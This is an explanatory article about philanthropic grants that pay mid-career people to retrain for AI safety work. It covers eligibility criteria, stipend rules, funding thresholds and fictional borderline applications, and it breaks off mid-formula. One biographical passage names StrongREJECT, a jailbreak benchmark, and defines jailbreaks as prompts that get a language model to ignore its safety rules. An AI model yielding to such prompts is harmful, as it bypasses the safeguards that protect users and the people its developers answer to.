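# When AI safety funders pay mid-career people to retrain

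## What a retraining grant is and who has paid for them

A retraining grant pays a person to spend a limited period studying, doing trial work or looking for a job so that they can move into a new field. Since 2019, a few philanthropic funders have made these grants in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. The funders also call them "upskilling" or "career transition" grants. Some recipients are students. Others are mid-career, which means they have worked professionally in another field for at least several years, though the funders set no fixed number.

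Alexandra Souly was a software engineer working on cloud automation at Microsoft when she took an AI safety course from the training organization BlueDot Impact and decided to change careers. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, paid for her master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of study to help her get the most out of it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, the grant let her quit her job without financial uncertainty.

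During the degree, Souly worked with doctoral students on how AI agents learn to cooperate. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, where she co-authored StrongREJECT, a benchmark for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules). From there she joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, where she now looks for signs that the most capable models are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Her story is a good example of what a grant can pay for, but Coefficient Giving picked it for its own program page, so it is a poor guide to what usually follows. The funder does not say how large the grant was or how many years Souly had worked.

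### The grant and its near relatives

People in the field use "grant", "fellowship" and "scholarship" loosely, and the differences matter to someone with a job to leave.

A fellowship is normally a place on somebody else's program. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programs that are open to outsiders and have a defined cohort, curriculum or mentorship structure. Several are for career-changers, including M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Most run once or twice a year and take applications only for a short window. Applicants for retraining grants write their own plans, find their own mentors and can usually apply in any month. Coefficient Giving has offered both retraining grants and fellowships. Its Century Fellowship, now closed, chose a small group of early-career people each year and supported them for two years.

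BlueDot's Career Transition Grants come with an adviser, weekly progress updates and a community of other recipients, but recipients still follow their own plans. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes the money as a "fellowship grant", neither a salary nor a contract for services.

A research grant pays for a piece of work, while a retraining grant pays for someone to prepare for work. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made small grants from 2017, gave both kinds in an early round. The fund published payout reports, which listed its grants for a period with the amounts, the purposes and sometimes the reasons. The report for this round is EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). Nikhil Kunapuli received $30,000 to study what complex systems science could contribute to AI safety, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in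 the field, were to assess the quality of the work. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to go through textbooks, rebuild well-known algorithms from scratch and read the safety literature before starting a doctorate. Lummis also planned some outputs, such as a public index of safety papers, but the fund was paying for preparation.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the Lummis grant, wrote that it was probably the recommendation he felt least confident about in that round. He had not had time to look closely at the applicant's references. He went ahead partly because the sum was the smallest in the round and the grant seemed unlikely to do much harm. He also supported it because he thought time for self-study can matter a great deal to people starting in the field, especially those on an academic path that would otherwise lead them straight into making AI more capable.

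Retraining grants can be hard to distinguish from research grants. In the same round, Tegan McCaslin received $30,000, nominally for independent research into AI forecasting. Habryka supported the grant largely because a good researcher who has left one organization needs money to live on while trying out at others. McCaslin had already worked in the field, so the grant funded a job search within it, but the same grant made for the same reason would count as retraining if she had come from a bank.

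Unlike a scholarship, a retraining grant need not pay for a degree. It can include tuition, as Souly's did, but a degree is only one of several possible routes, and a funder may prefer another. The two funders with open programs disagree about funding degrees. Open Philanthropy began by funding graduate study and long treated it as the core of its program. BlueDot generally refuses to pay for a master's or a doctorate because it thinks a degree is not the most direct way into useful work for most people. It allows exceptions, and would have had to make one to pay Souly's tuition.

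Funders also support career changes by paying organizations instead of the people changing careers. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported on 28 grants to organizations that help people into high-impact careers. It had meant these grants to focus on mid-career and senior professionals, which is the clearest statement by any of these funders that it wanted to reach experienced people. Most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements, and it did not go mainly to AI safety. Thirteen of the grants were tied to no single cause, and global health and development was the most common cause among the rest.

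### Open Philanthropy's program, from graduate students to professors

Open Philanthropy published its first description of the program on August 31, 2020, according to the EA Forum's entry *Open Philanthropy*. The forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which supplied much of the early money and many of the early applicants in AI safety. At first the program excluded mid-career people by definition. A later call for applications, *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*, offered support to "early-career individuals", primarily for graduate study and secondarily for other one-off ways of building skills and credentials.

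The first sums came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended about $1.77 million over two years in February 2021. A year later it recommended about $4.83 million, also over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* lists both under the heading "Scholarship Support".

In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed the program "career development and transition funding" (CDTF) and explicitly opened it to later-career people. It also listed uses other than degrees that the grants could cover: unpaid internships, independent study, periods of career exploration, postdoctoral posts, professional certificates and online courses. Open Philanthropy said it had already been funding such things in practice, and it still expected graduate study to take a large fraction of the grants.

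Coefficient Giving's program page illustrates the new scope with imaginary applicants. Three are clearly mid-career: an experienced management consultant who wants three months to explore options and apply for jobs, a former senior machine learning engineer who wants six months of independent study, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute. The page also lists a final-year undergraduate and a recent physics PhD. The program covers biological risks and other global catastrophes as well as AI.

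Open Philanthropy reported a total of $6,725,013 in career grants for 2022 to 2024, on a page last updated in April 2025, and has published no later total. The earlier awards can't safely be added to this figure, because it may already include the one from February 2022. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the funder's 2025 giving at over $1 billion, so three years of career grants came to less than one percent of a single year's spending.

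### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF made grants on a smaller scale and with fewer fixed categories. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, and its part-time managers mostly did other work in the field. The Lummis grant of spring 2019 is the earliest clear retraining grant in its records. That August the fund gave Joar Skalse $10,000 to learn machine learning so that he could start productive safety research sooner. By the following spring, the fund was using the words "career transition". EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) lists $40,000 for Tushant Jha to work on AI alignment and long-term strategy, and to retrain for that work.

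These were a handful of grants among many for research, events and organizations. In June 2021, according to EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the LTFF began to take applications at any time. From about 2022 it made many more grants for retraining. By its closure in 2026 it had made over 820 grants of all kinds, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $42,000, but that includes grants to established nonprofits as well as to individuals learning to code, so it is a poor guide to what a career-changer received.

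### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact taught before it made grants. It called its grant program "The Bridge" while designing it, and *The Bridge* described selective grants for people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their current career. The program has the plainest purpose of those covered here, which BlueDot summarizes as "Funding to leave your job and transition into the field". Recipients cannot hold even a part-time job alongside the grant.

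By November 2026 BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million across 84 Career Transition Grants, about $63,000 each. These grants range from $20,000 to $200,000 and cover biosecurity as well as AI safety. BlueDot also makes Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 for a project or a period of exploration, which can cover living costs. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 of these awards, worth $4.3 million in total, or roughly $3,200 each. Some of them probably paid for the first few weeks of retraining, so the 84 larger grants are not all that BlueDot has spent on people changing fields. A third program, the Seed Grants, funds people who want to start an organization, including career-changers, and had made 19 awards worth $1.5 million.

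None of these funders publishes its totals by career stage. Every sum above includes people in their early twenties, and outsiders can't tell what share went to people with ten years in another profession. BlueDot's figure is probably the closest to a mid-career total because BlueDot assumes that recipients have a job to leave, but that could include a recent graduate with a year of work.

The funders are also connected, so an applicant who approached all three was not getting three wholly independent opinions. Open Philanthropy awarded BlueDot about $2.5 million in general support in August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. It had also supported EA Funds, and the LTFF's chair was at one time on Open Philanthropy's staff. *EA Funds organisational update* announced that the chair would step down, as part of an effort to put more distance between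 EA Funds and Open Philanthropy.

### The changes of 2026

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that "for the next several weeks" it would evaluate CDTF applications jointly with BlueDot, while keeping the final decision on funding. Their programs are the two largest open programs for career-changers in AI safety, although one pays for degrees and the other mostly does not. Coefficient Giving has not published an end date or an extension, so it is unclear whether the arrangement continued past the spring.

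The larger change came on August 11, when EA Funds announced that it was closing the LTFF and opening a successor, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund*. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, noting that the other managers might not share all of them. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but several funders had since built programs that handle large numbers of applications. Parikh named career transition grants among the areas they now cover.

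He also doubted that the field's greatest need was more time spent evaluating applications. He thought it needed people who notice important, neglected ideas and act on them, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to become such a person because it leaves little contact with the work itself. But the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds, was better served by dedicated staff, particularly for the many small grants in which the LTFF specialized. The managers had other projects that they thought were more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together.

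Parikh's last reason for closing is the most relevant to retraining. He found some grants legally complex for CEA to make, including those to individuals, to companies, and for work close to political advocacy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he was adjusting what he would consider to suit the charity's operations. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but he no longer wanted to make it himself. He did not cite poor results from retraining grants as a reason to close.

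The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's remit, and planned to distribute much of that through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They gave about $0.9 million to the successor. If applicants had agreed to sharing, the managers passed their pending applications to Lightcone Commons so they did not need to apply again.

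The successor is the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. Parikh said the fund has a new name because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and a new team should earn its own record. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities, likewise treats the two funds separately. It explains in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it had relied on the LTFF after evaluating it in 2023, but does not extend that conclusion to TAIF, which it has yet to evaluate.

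Individuals can apply at any time to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* (TAIF), which typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It can fund training for researchers and practitioners, but it is mainly interested in starting new projects and organizations. It is unclear how much of the LTFF's retraining work it will take over. The team has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, with breakdowns by cause and grant size, but has not mentioned a breakdown by career stage.

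## What funders ask an applicant to show

Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact both publish criteria for people who want to change careers. EA Funds has said much less about how TAIF will judge them. When it launched the fund, EA Funds wrote that the field already had plenty of programs for developing people, including upskilling grants, but too few organizations that could put funding to use. Someone who only wants to study is probably better off trying Coefficient Giving or BlueDot Impact first.

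Coefficient Giving's criteria seem stable, since it was using the same wording in May 2025 under its old name. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact was still aiming its Career Transition Grants at people it already knew, such as course participants, alumni and facilitators, but by November it no longer expected applicants to have any prior connection.

Both funders keep the paperwork short.

| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants |
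|---|---|---|
| Written application | Proposal and personal statement of up to 250 words each, half-page budget, CV, any academic transcripts, a few further questions | A form that takes about 45 minutes, covering recent work, milestones, budget and how the work could reduce catastrophic risk |
| Further checks | Sometimes outside advisers or a brief video interview | Sometimes a work sample, follow-up question, expert opinion or reference; interviews for selected applicants |
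| Time to a decision | Aims for six weeks | About two weeks |
| Duties during the grant | Report other income and funding | Weekly updates, regular check-ins and a closing report |

### Ability and engagement

Coefficient Giving is "particularly interested" in people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future, and whose skills could let them contribute substantially. It words this as a preference rather than a requirement, and does not define deep engagement. Applicants have little more than a CV and two 250-word statements to show it.

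BlueDot Impact looks mainly for concrete recent action, "not only an intention to enter the field". Its examples are research, writing, technical work, policy work and organizing. Applicants don't need a background in AI safety and can offer strong analogous work from another field. Those with no work sample can explain what other evidence BlueDot should use.

An information security specialist who has protected a bank's systems for fifteen years but only started thinking about AI last month might have the skills Coefficient Giving wants but not much engagement. Her standing with BlueDot is harder to judge. BlueDot counts "professional achievements" as evidence, but under a heading about applicants who are "already moving". In its advice on who should apply, it asks for "relevant ability or recent momentum", and her record would satisfy that on ability alone. She would be safer if she did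 a small piece of relevant work before applying.

Open Philanthropy once gave a more specific picture of the experienced people it hoped to attract. Julian Hazell talked to AI governance experts about what kinds of people the field lacked, then described twelve types of applicant in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (2023). AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Most of the twelve already have a profession. They include:

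- a hardware engineer from a company such as Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, interested in hardware that could help countries and companies coordinate on AI risk
- an information security specialist from a major technology company who wants to protect advanced AI systems from theft
- a lawyer or legal scholar who knows technology, antitrust or liability law
- a Washington policy professional with a record of getting policies changed
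- a national security expert with experience of treaties.

These people would bring expertise the field lacked, and the grant would give them time to apply it to AI. Hazell also wanted to hear from people with at least ten years of professional experience, excellent interpersonal and management skills, and an interest in moving into policy. He named no particular profession, so this is the profile an experienced generalist could most easily fit.

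The hardware engineer Hazell describes has only "recently become interested" in the subject, which fits poorly with a preference for deep engagement. Open Philanthropy may have been willing to accept a newcomer whose skills were rare enough. But Hazell was describing people he was personally excited about rather than setting rules, and he said many other profiles were promising too.

### A plan that may fail

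Coefficient Giving expects applicants to have thought critically, and in reasonable detail, about how the study or trial period could lead to a career and how that career could reduce risk. A software engineer who explains convincingly how a course would lead to a machine learning job could still fall short by not explaining how that job would reduce risk. Coefficient Giving accepts plans that are "uncertain or even unlikely to work out", and neither funder expects applicants to know how their careers will turn out.

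BlueDot Impact asks for much the same reasoning under the name "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to the intended result. Applicants should also bring "a serious hypothesis" about where they could contribute, a way to find out if it is wrong, and milestones at which they will decide whether to go on. The plan should produce useful work or information even if the original path fails. BlueDot then follows the plan through the weekly updates and check-ins, where the adviser and recipient decide whether to continue, change or narrow it.

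In April, BlueDot Impact put more emphasis on exploration than it did later in the year. It described the grant as time for upskilling, looking at opportunities and building a network, and told applicants to plan on talking to people, trying short projects and applying for jobs, not "six months alone with a laptop." By November, the first use it listed was producing research, policy work, technical work or "another substantial output". Applicants can still test an uncertain path, but a plan consisting mostly of reading and conversations probably looks weaker now than in the spring.

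### Whether the person needs the money

The two funders differ most clearly in how they define need. Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, by which it means that a candidate can't find enough funding elsewhere, or can find only funding with significant restrictions. A doctoral student whose university stipend comes with heavy teaching duties could still qualify. It warns that it may turn down promising people who have secured equivalent support from another source.

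BlueDot Impact asks applicants how its money would change their career move's "timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood of happening". It says the move need not be impossible without its help, so someone who would change careers anyway, but two years later or only in the evenings, has a good answer.

In practice the gap may be narrower than the wording suggests. Bryce Cai, the co-founder of a computational biology startup, received three to six months of support for a move into technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving presents him as a success, though he told the funder only that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant.

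Coefficient Giving applies the same idea after it makes an award, and requires recipients to report other income. Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* set the rules for degrees, while the "Research Scholarship Guidelines" on the same page treat a grant for self-study or exploration as payment for a number of hours. Someone who takes a full-time job before the grant period ends returns the money for the remaining time. Someone who takes a part-time job normally keeps the money but studies for an extra week for every 40 hours of other paid work.

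The research guidelines give the example of a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study. The recipient takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months and so loses about one month of study. By default, Open Philanthropy would extend the grant to seven months without adding money. If the recipient preferred to stop after six, Open Philanthropy would expect $5,000 back for the lost month. A recipient who received a second grant for the same purpose would normally have to return the overlapping part, unless the other funder explicitly intended a top-up. BlueDot also takes back unspent money when a recipient finds a full-time role.

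Neither funder's published criteria mention savings, a partner's income or children. Coefficient Giving mentions other funding, but most people would not take that to include personal savings. Either funder could still ask about personal finances on its form or in an interview.

### Degrees, self-study and part-time work

Coefficient Giving pays for degrees as well as self-study and exploration. People who want a degree can apply before they know where they will be admitted, and one application can cover several similar programs. The funder's hypothetical applicants include someone who wants to attend law school or get a master's in public policy in order to work in government. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also listed someone planning to attend journalism school, but that example is no longer on the list.

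BlueDot Impact generally does not fund degrees. It invites people who think they are exceptions to make their case, but does not say what would persuade it. The argument most likely to succeed seems to be that a profession requires the degree. Wanting a more structured way to study machine learning seems a weaker argument, because BlueDot thinks people can usually learn it faster by another route.

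BlueDot also requires recipients to work on the transition full-time, while Coefficient Giving does not. It supported Robi Rahman, who was moving out of chemical engineering, through four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's in data science. For people who can't give up their whole salary, this difference may matter more than the disagreement over degrees.

The smaller Rapid Grants are BlueDot Impact's nearest equivalent to Coefficient Giving's program. When awarding them, BlueDot looks for "a worthwhile direction", evidence that the person can make progress and a clear role for the money. It does not list full-time work as a condition. But BlueDot cannot send grants of any kind to 23 countries, including India and China, while Coefficient Giving's program is open to applicants anywhere.

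The LTFF's fullest published account of how it judged a skill-building grant also concerns a degree. The payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, describes a $40,680 grant for nine months of Gabriel Mukobi's tuition at Stanford, for a master's in computer science with a focus on technical AI governance. Mukobi was a student who had come straight through the university, not a mid-career applicant.

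The managers counted several things in his favor. He had a perfect grade average across courses that included six at graduate level, he had done internships on difficult alignment problems, and he had started and led a student AI alignment group. Some of them doubted the research directions he proposed. Those doubts might have ruled out a research grant, but the managers did not consider them critical for a grant meant to build his skills and career. They were also unsure how valuable a master's degree was in general.

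To decide, the fund's managers compared Mukobi with graduates they would only just have chosen to support from MATS, a research program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers thought Mukobi was more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate and better at finding strategic directions on his own. They expected a master's student to face fewer personal risks than an independent researcher, because universities offer more social support, and Mukobi already knew Stanford. The degree would also help if he later wanted a doctorate or a policy job. But he would probably get less mentoring on alignment than MATS graduates whom the fund paid to continue their work.

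Mukobi was a student, but an experienced applicant can still learn from how the managers assessed him. They asked whether he was a better use of the money than the next person they could fund, rather than judging his plan in isolation. A 40-year-old engineer would have faced the same comparison, often with people who had already spent months doing supervised safety research. The account does not show how much weight the fund would have given a long record in another field.

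### How long the money lasts

Coefficient Giving's grants to individuals are one-off by default, according to Mathieu Putz, who worked on the Open Philanthropy team that ran the program. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that most grants lasted less than a year, with doctorates the main exception, and that most recipients did not apply again. When the program paid for independent research, staff sometimes told people that a renewal was unlikely.

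Putz was answering Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager, who had advised people against making large career changes that relied on Open Philanthropy's money. Habryka thought that most transitions take longer than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on fitting the funder's political priorities or reputational concerns. He told readers to discount staff's informal promises of future grants, or of an "exit grant" to ease the end of one. He thought the same was true of many funders, perhaps most, but that people were especially inclined to trust Open Philanthropy. He advised negotiating for two or three years of funding, or finding another funder willing to cover a further year or two.

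Habryka was a persistent critic of Open Philanthropy, which by his account would no longer fund his organization, Lightcone. Readers may want to discount his explanation of its motives, but his practical advice doesn't depend on that explanation. Putz thought short grants were reasonable because recipients know the terms when they accept, and Habryka agreed that much of the funding could sensibly be short. If grants aren't renewed by default, an applicant has to fit the job search inside the grant period or keep savings for afterward.

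Grantees sometimes receive a second grant. Cecil Abungu received one grant to move from constitutional law into AI governance research and another for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to Coefficient Giving. But the second was a new award for a different activity, and he could not have counted on it when he accepted the first.

BlueDot funds "a defined period" and has not published a default policy on renewals. Its advisers discuss whether to continue a plan at regular check-ins, but the published terms don't commit BlueDot to pay beyond the agreed period.

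### Three invented applicants

Suppose a senior machine learning engineer has left an AI company with enough savings to live on for a year, and wants six months to study AI safety and look for a role. One of Coefficient Giving's hypothetical applicants is very similar, and also wants six months. That applicant wants to "gain context" on AI risk, which suggests that a strong engineer doesn't need to be an expert already. The engineer has no other funder, so she meets the test of need if it is read literally. But on a stricter reading, the grant makes no difference because she could pay for the six months from her savings.

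BlueDot would probably press her harder on this. If she would do the same study without a grant, she won't have a good answer when it asks what the money would change. She would do better to propose something her savings don't cover, such as a longer research project with a public result. She doesn't have to pretend to be short of money, as long as she says what she would do differently with the grant. Neither funder has said whether people should use up their savings first.

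The next applicant is a software engineer with a partner and two children who has never trained a model and wants to do technical safety research. He has the clearest financial need of the three and probably the weakest evidence of ability. Coefficient Giving describes an imaginary software engineer who wants three months to earn certificates in information security, but that field is much closer to software engineering than machine learning research is. Alexandra Souly moved from software engineering into machine learning research by taking a degree. Coefficient Giving could fund a degree for this applicant too, while BlueDot would have to make an exception.

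He could instead propose full-time self-study to BlueDot and offer his software as analogous work. BlueDot agrees the amount with the applicant based on their "plan and needs", so the grant could cover a family's costs, but he would have to give up even part-time work. Coefficient Giving's rules would let him keep some paid hours and study over a longer period. Before asking either funder to replace his salary, he could use a Rapid Grant to complete a small machine learning project, which would give him the recent evidence he lacks. He has the most to lose if the money runs out before he finds a job, so for him the one-off rule is almost a reason not to resign. He might consider whether he needs to become a researcher, since a security role would use more of what he knows.

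The last applicant is an experienced management consultant who wants three months to explore how she could help and to apply for jobs. She matches one of Coefficient Giving's examples in every detail, and the funder counts job applications as part of the funded activity, so she is eligible, but that doesn't guarantee her a grant. Her case would probably be decided by what the example leaves out, which is what she has read, whom she has talked to and why she thinks consulting skills would reduce catastrophic risk. A consultant who had spent a few weekends helping a safety organization with its hiring would have much more to put in her 250 words.

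BlueDot Impact sends requests under $20,000 to Rapid Grants, which could include a modest three-month budget. For a larger request, she would need a Career Transition Grant and a plan that produces something useful even if it doesn't lead to a job. She doesn't have to know what role she wants, but a plan consisting only of three months of interviews and applications would be weak under BlueDot's current criteria. She could strengthen it by testing one idea, for instance by doing a short operations project for two organizations and writing up what they lacked. If the exploration convinced her to start an organization, BlueDot's Seed Grants or TAIF would suit her better than either funder's retraining grants.

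BlueDot was helping to evaluate Coefficient Giving's applications in May 2026, so it is also unclear whose standards would have applied to any of the three if they had applied then. Coefficient Giving made the final decisions, but the funders did not explain how they handled a request that one would normally support and the other refuse, such as the software engineer's master's degree.

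## How much funders pay and how strong a case must be

### Seventy percent of usual pay

The LTFF typically offered people who wanted to try AI alignment research about six months of funding at 70% of what they would have earned in their usual work. If the trial went well, it could continue the support. Neither BlueDot Impact nor Coefficient Giving has published a formula for replacing a salary.

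An engineer on $200,000 a year would have earned $100,000 in six months, so the fund would pay 70% of that, or $70,000. One of its guest managers, who helped the permanent managers evaluate applications, said the fund withheld the other 30% basically to prevent "grift", meaning to deter people who only wanted the money. The same manager said someone who could earn $300,000 a year would probably get less than 70%, which would be $105,000 for six months. Someone on $50,000 might reasonably get the full $25,000, or even more. Local living costs, a family to support and the quality of the research also affected the amount.

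Caleb Parikh described the procedure in an appendix to the payout report *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). The manager handling an application estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place where they planned to work. If the request was close to 70% of that estimate, the fund paid it. If not, the manager considered changing the amount, but was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so an applicant who asked for too little out of modesty could easily be underpaid.

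For a machine learning engineer, "similar work" and "usual work" imply about the same pay. The difference is large for a lawyer on $300,000 who wants to learn machine learning from scratch, because beginners in that field earn far less than she does. Parikh's wording suggests using the lower figure, and the guest manager's suggests the higher one. Neither Parikh nor the guest manager discussed this case, though it must come up often with people who have had long careers in other fields.

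A stipend of 70% of industry pay was also worth less than a salary of the same amount. Oliver Habryka, who used "industry stipend minus 30%" as his own rule, thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. On that basis, a stipend at an annual rate of $140,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $100,000 to $117,000, so the engineer on $200,000 gives up nearly half her pay. Habryka wanted stipends high enough that talented people wouldn't just stay in industry. But by 2023 he was having doubts, because the field had lost a major source of donations when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He thought the fund might have to pay substantially less and lose some good people.

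The fund's grants varied widely in size. Bergal and colleagues list three six-month grants for study combined with research or projects: $6,000 to Iván Godoy, who also planned to start a group in Buenos Aires; $50,000 to Rusheb Shah; and $65,000 to an anonymous recipient. They don't give salaries or career stages, so outsiders can't tell how often the fund followed its rule.

The managers also disagreed about the rule itself. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Linch Zhang (2023) wrote that they argued about unusually high requests, among other things. On a simple expected-value view, an expensive person is worth funding if they are good enough. Other considerations were fairness among grantees, equal sacrifice between grantees and managers, and respect for pay norms in other fields.

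Zhang's example was a graduate student in a technical subject. Giving her 70% of her industry pay would look odd and cost the fund far more than a normal doctoral stipend. But a normal stipend would leave her worse off than grantees outside universities, even if her work mattered more. Academic prestige wouldn't compensate, since most of the fund's grantees in academia didn't want to become professors and had often gone there for the technical mentoring. A senior applicant raises the same problem, because 70% of a high salary could support two or three newcomers.

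### A threshold that moved with the money

In a Long-Term Future Fund post for donors in August 2023, Zhang and Parikh explained how the fund scored applications. One manager led each evaluation and scored the application from -5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above its funding threshold.

A score of zero was supposed to mean that the grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score that it would do harm, but managers did not always apply the scale strictly. One manager gave a low positive score to a grant that seemed only slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave a negative score but offered to withdraw it if others felt strongly. Scores were precise only near the threshold, since the managers mainly needed to know which side of it a grant fell on.

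At the question session, Zhang said that two or three people usually rated each application, while Habryka said that one manager evaluated most applications and the chair then checked the result. When opinions differed, according to Zhang and colleagues, the fund tended to approve a grant if one manager was very excited about it and the others felt neutral. An applicant who strongly impressed one manager therefore had a better chance than one whom they all found acceptable.

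The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. It peaked around September and had returned to about its early-2023 level by the next payout report. An application that scored 2.7 would have passed in October 2022, failed in October 2023 and probably passed again in October 2024.

The reason was mostly a shortage of money. In spring 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month, and on July 3 it had just under $1 million in reserve. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the higher threshold introduced at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year.

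From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, counting those it rejected without a full evaluation as part of the total. From May 2023 to March 2024, it accepted 19.3%, or 159 of 825. It received roughly 75 applications a month in both periods, so an increase in applications doesn't explain the fall. These rates cover every kind of grant and every career stage, and the fund did not publish a separate rate for retraining.

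Coefficient Giving has no quota and intends to fund every application above its "general funding bar", but it has not published that bar as a number. The LTFF's examples are still the best public guide to how strong a case a funder has required.

### Cases near the line

For the August 2023 post, Zhang created fictional applications by blending real ones. He and Parikh sorted them by how much money the fund would need over six months to afford them. Several involved changing fields or further training.

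| Six-month budget needed | Fictional applicant and plan | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Physics PhD student, four months to move into AI safety | $7,500 |
| $1 million | Technology policy consultant, six months advising a US think tank on a new existential risk division | $50,000 |
| $5 million | Cybersecurity PhD graduate, study of AI safety and original research | $50 an hour |
| $7.5 million | Computer science PhD graduate, a year in a new research area after an earlier study grant without substantial results | $85,000 |
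| $10 million | Junior software engineer, six more months of alignment research with a budget for study | $40,000 |
| $10 million | Master's student, a degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI | $75,000 |

The threshold at the time fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels, so the physicist and the consultant would have passed. The software engineer would have passed only if the fund's threshold had been lower than it ever was. One obvious difference is that the physicist cost less than $2,000 a month and the engineer nearly $7,000. But Zhang and Parikh gave few details about how good either applicant was, which they said mattered a great deal in real decisions, so the examples don't prove that the fund preferred physicists to engineers.

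Zhang also described a typical applicant near the line as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to take an AI safety course, or to read enough to decide which risks mattered most. Such people had shown some interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. He thought most would score a little below 2.5. A stronger record in a relevant area or more evidence of dedication would help.

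The fund's closest example to a mid-career engineer is a fictional applicant from November 2023. He had worked as a software engineer at prominent technology companies for seven years, had already changed careers successfully once, and helped run a local effective altruism group. He wanted $50,000 for six months to take courses, run experiments on the inner workings of a game-playing AI, and prepare for job interviews. That rate was half his previous salary, which implies he had earned about $200,000 a year.

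The fund narrowly rejected him, even though he had seven years of good experience and was willing to take half pay. When the fund's threshold fell the following year, Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the same list as grants it would now narrowly accept.

In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more borderline cases, none of which involved only self-study. Most applicants planned specific research or policy work, two were doctoral students, and one ran a program to develop people in Southeast Asia. One kept a full-time industry job and asked for $6,000 to do interpretability research at weekends. These cases were fictionalized too, and the fund did not say which it had accepted, so they can't show that it had stopped paying for self-study.

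They do fit what Zhang wrote at about the same time in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* (2024). The fund was making fewer transition grants to people just starting out, partly because BlueDot's courses and MATS now met some of that need. It was making more grants to people already successful in mid-career, and to people with some training who could do useful research immediately. More than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund, so a newcomer with only a study plan had strong competition.

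### Whether a trial is worth the money

The argument for paying people to try out a new field depends on four claims:

1. A few of the people who try it turn out to be unusually good.
2. A trial of several months reveals this better than an application does.
3. The grant causes the trial.
4. The expected gain is greater than the cost.

LTFF managers mostly assumed that some people would prove exceptional. At the same Ask Us Anything session, fund manager Daniel Eth wrote that for many grantees near the threshold, the main expected benefit was the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. He thought a decent number of people could be worth ten times as much as a researcher who is only just worth funding, and he could imagine rare cases of a hundred times as much. His colleague Lauro Langosco guessed that having one more full-time safety researcher from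 2023 was worth between $500,000 and $10 million in 2028 money.

Funders learn the most from a trial when the person is changing the kind of work they do. An engineer's career may show that she finishes difficult projects, but it is little evidence of whether she will have good research ideas. An information security specialist who plans to do the same job at a safety organization has much less to find out, and an employer could probably judge her from an interview and her record.

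It is harder to be confident that the grant causes the trial, because experienced people are more likely than students to have savings, and some can study in the evenings. Zhang also noted in 2024 that companies, universities and governments had become more willing to hire junior researchers and train them on the job. As that becomes more common, fewer people need a grant to get started.

As a benchmark for comparing gain with cost, Eth put the cost of a marginal alignment researcher at about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, which makes money a year from now worth about a tenth less than money today, paying that sum forever is equivalent to paying $1 million now ($100,000 divided by 0.10). Eth acknowledged that careers don't last forever, but at this discount rate their length makes little difference. Twenty years at $100,000 come to about $850,000, so someone of 45 is not a much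 worse investment than someone of 25.

No funder has published a formula for deciding on retraining grants. As a simple illustration, suppose that a grant pays if

p × d × V > C

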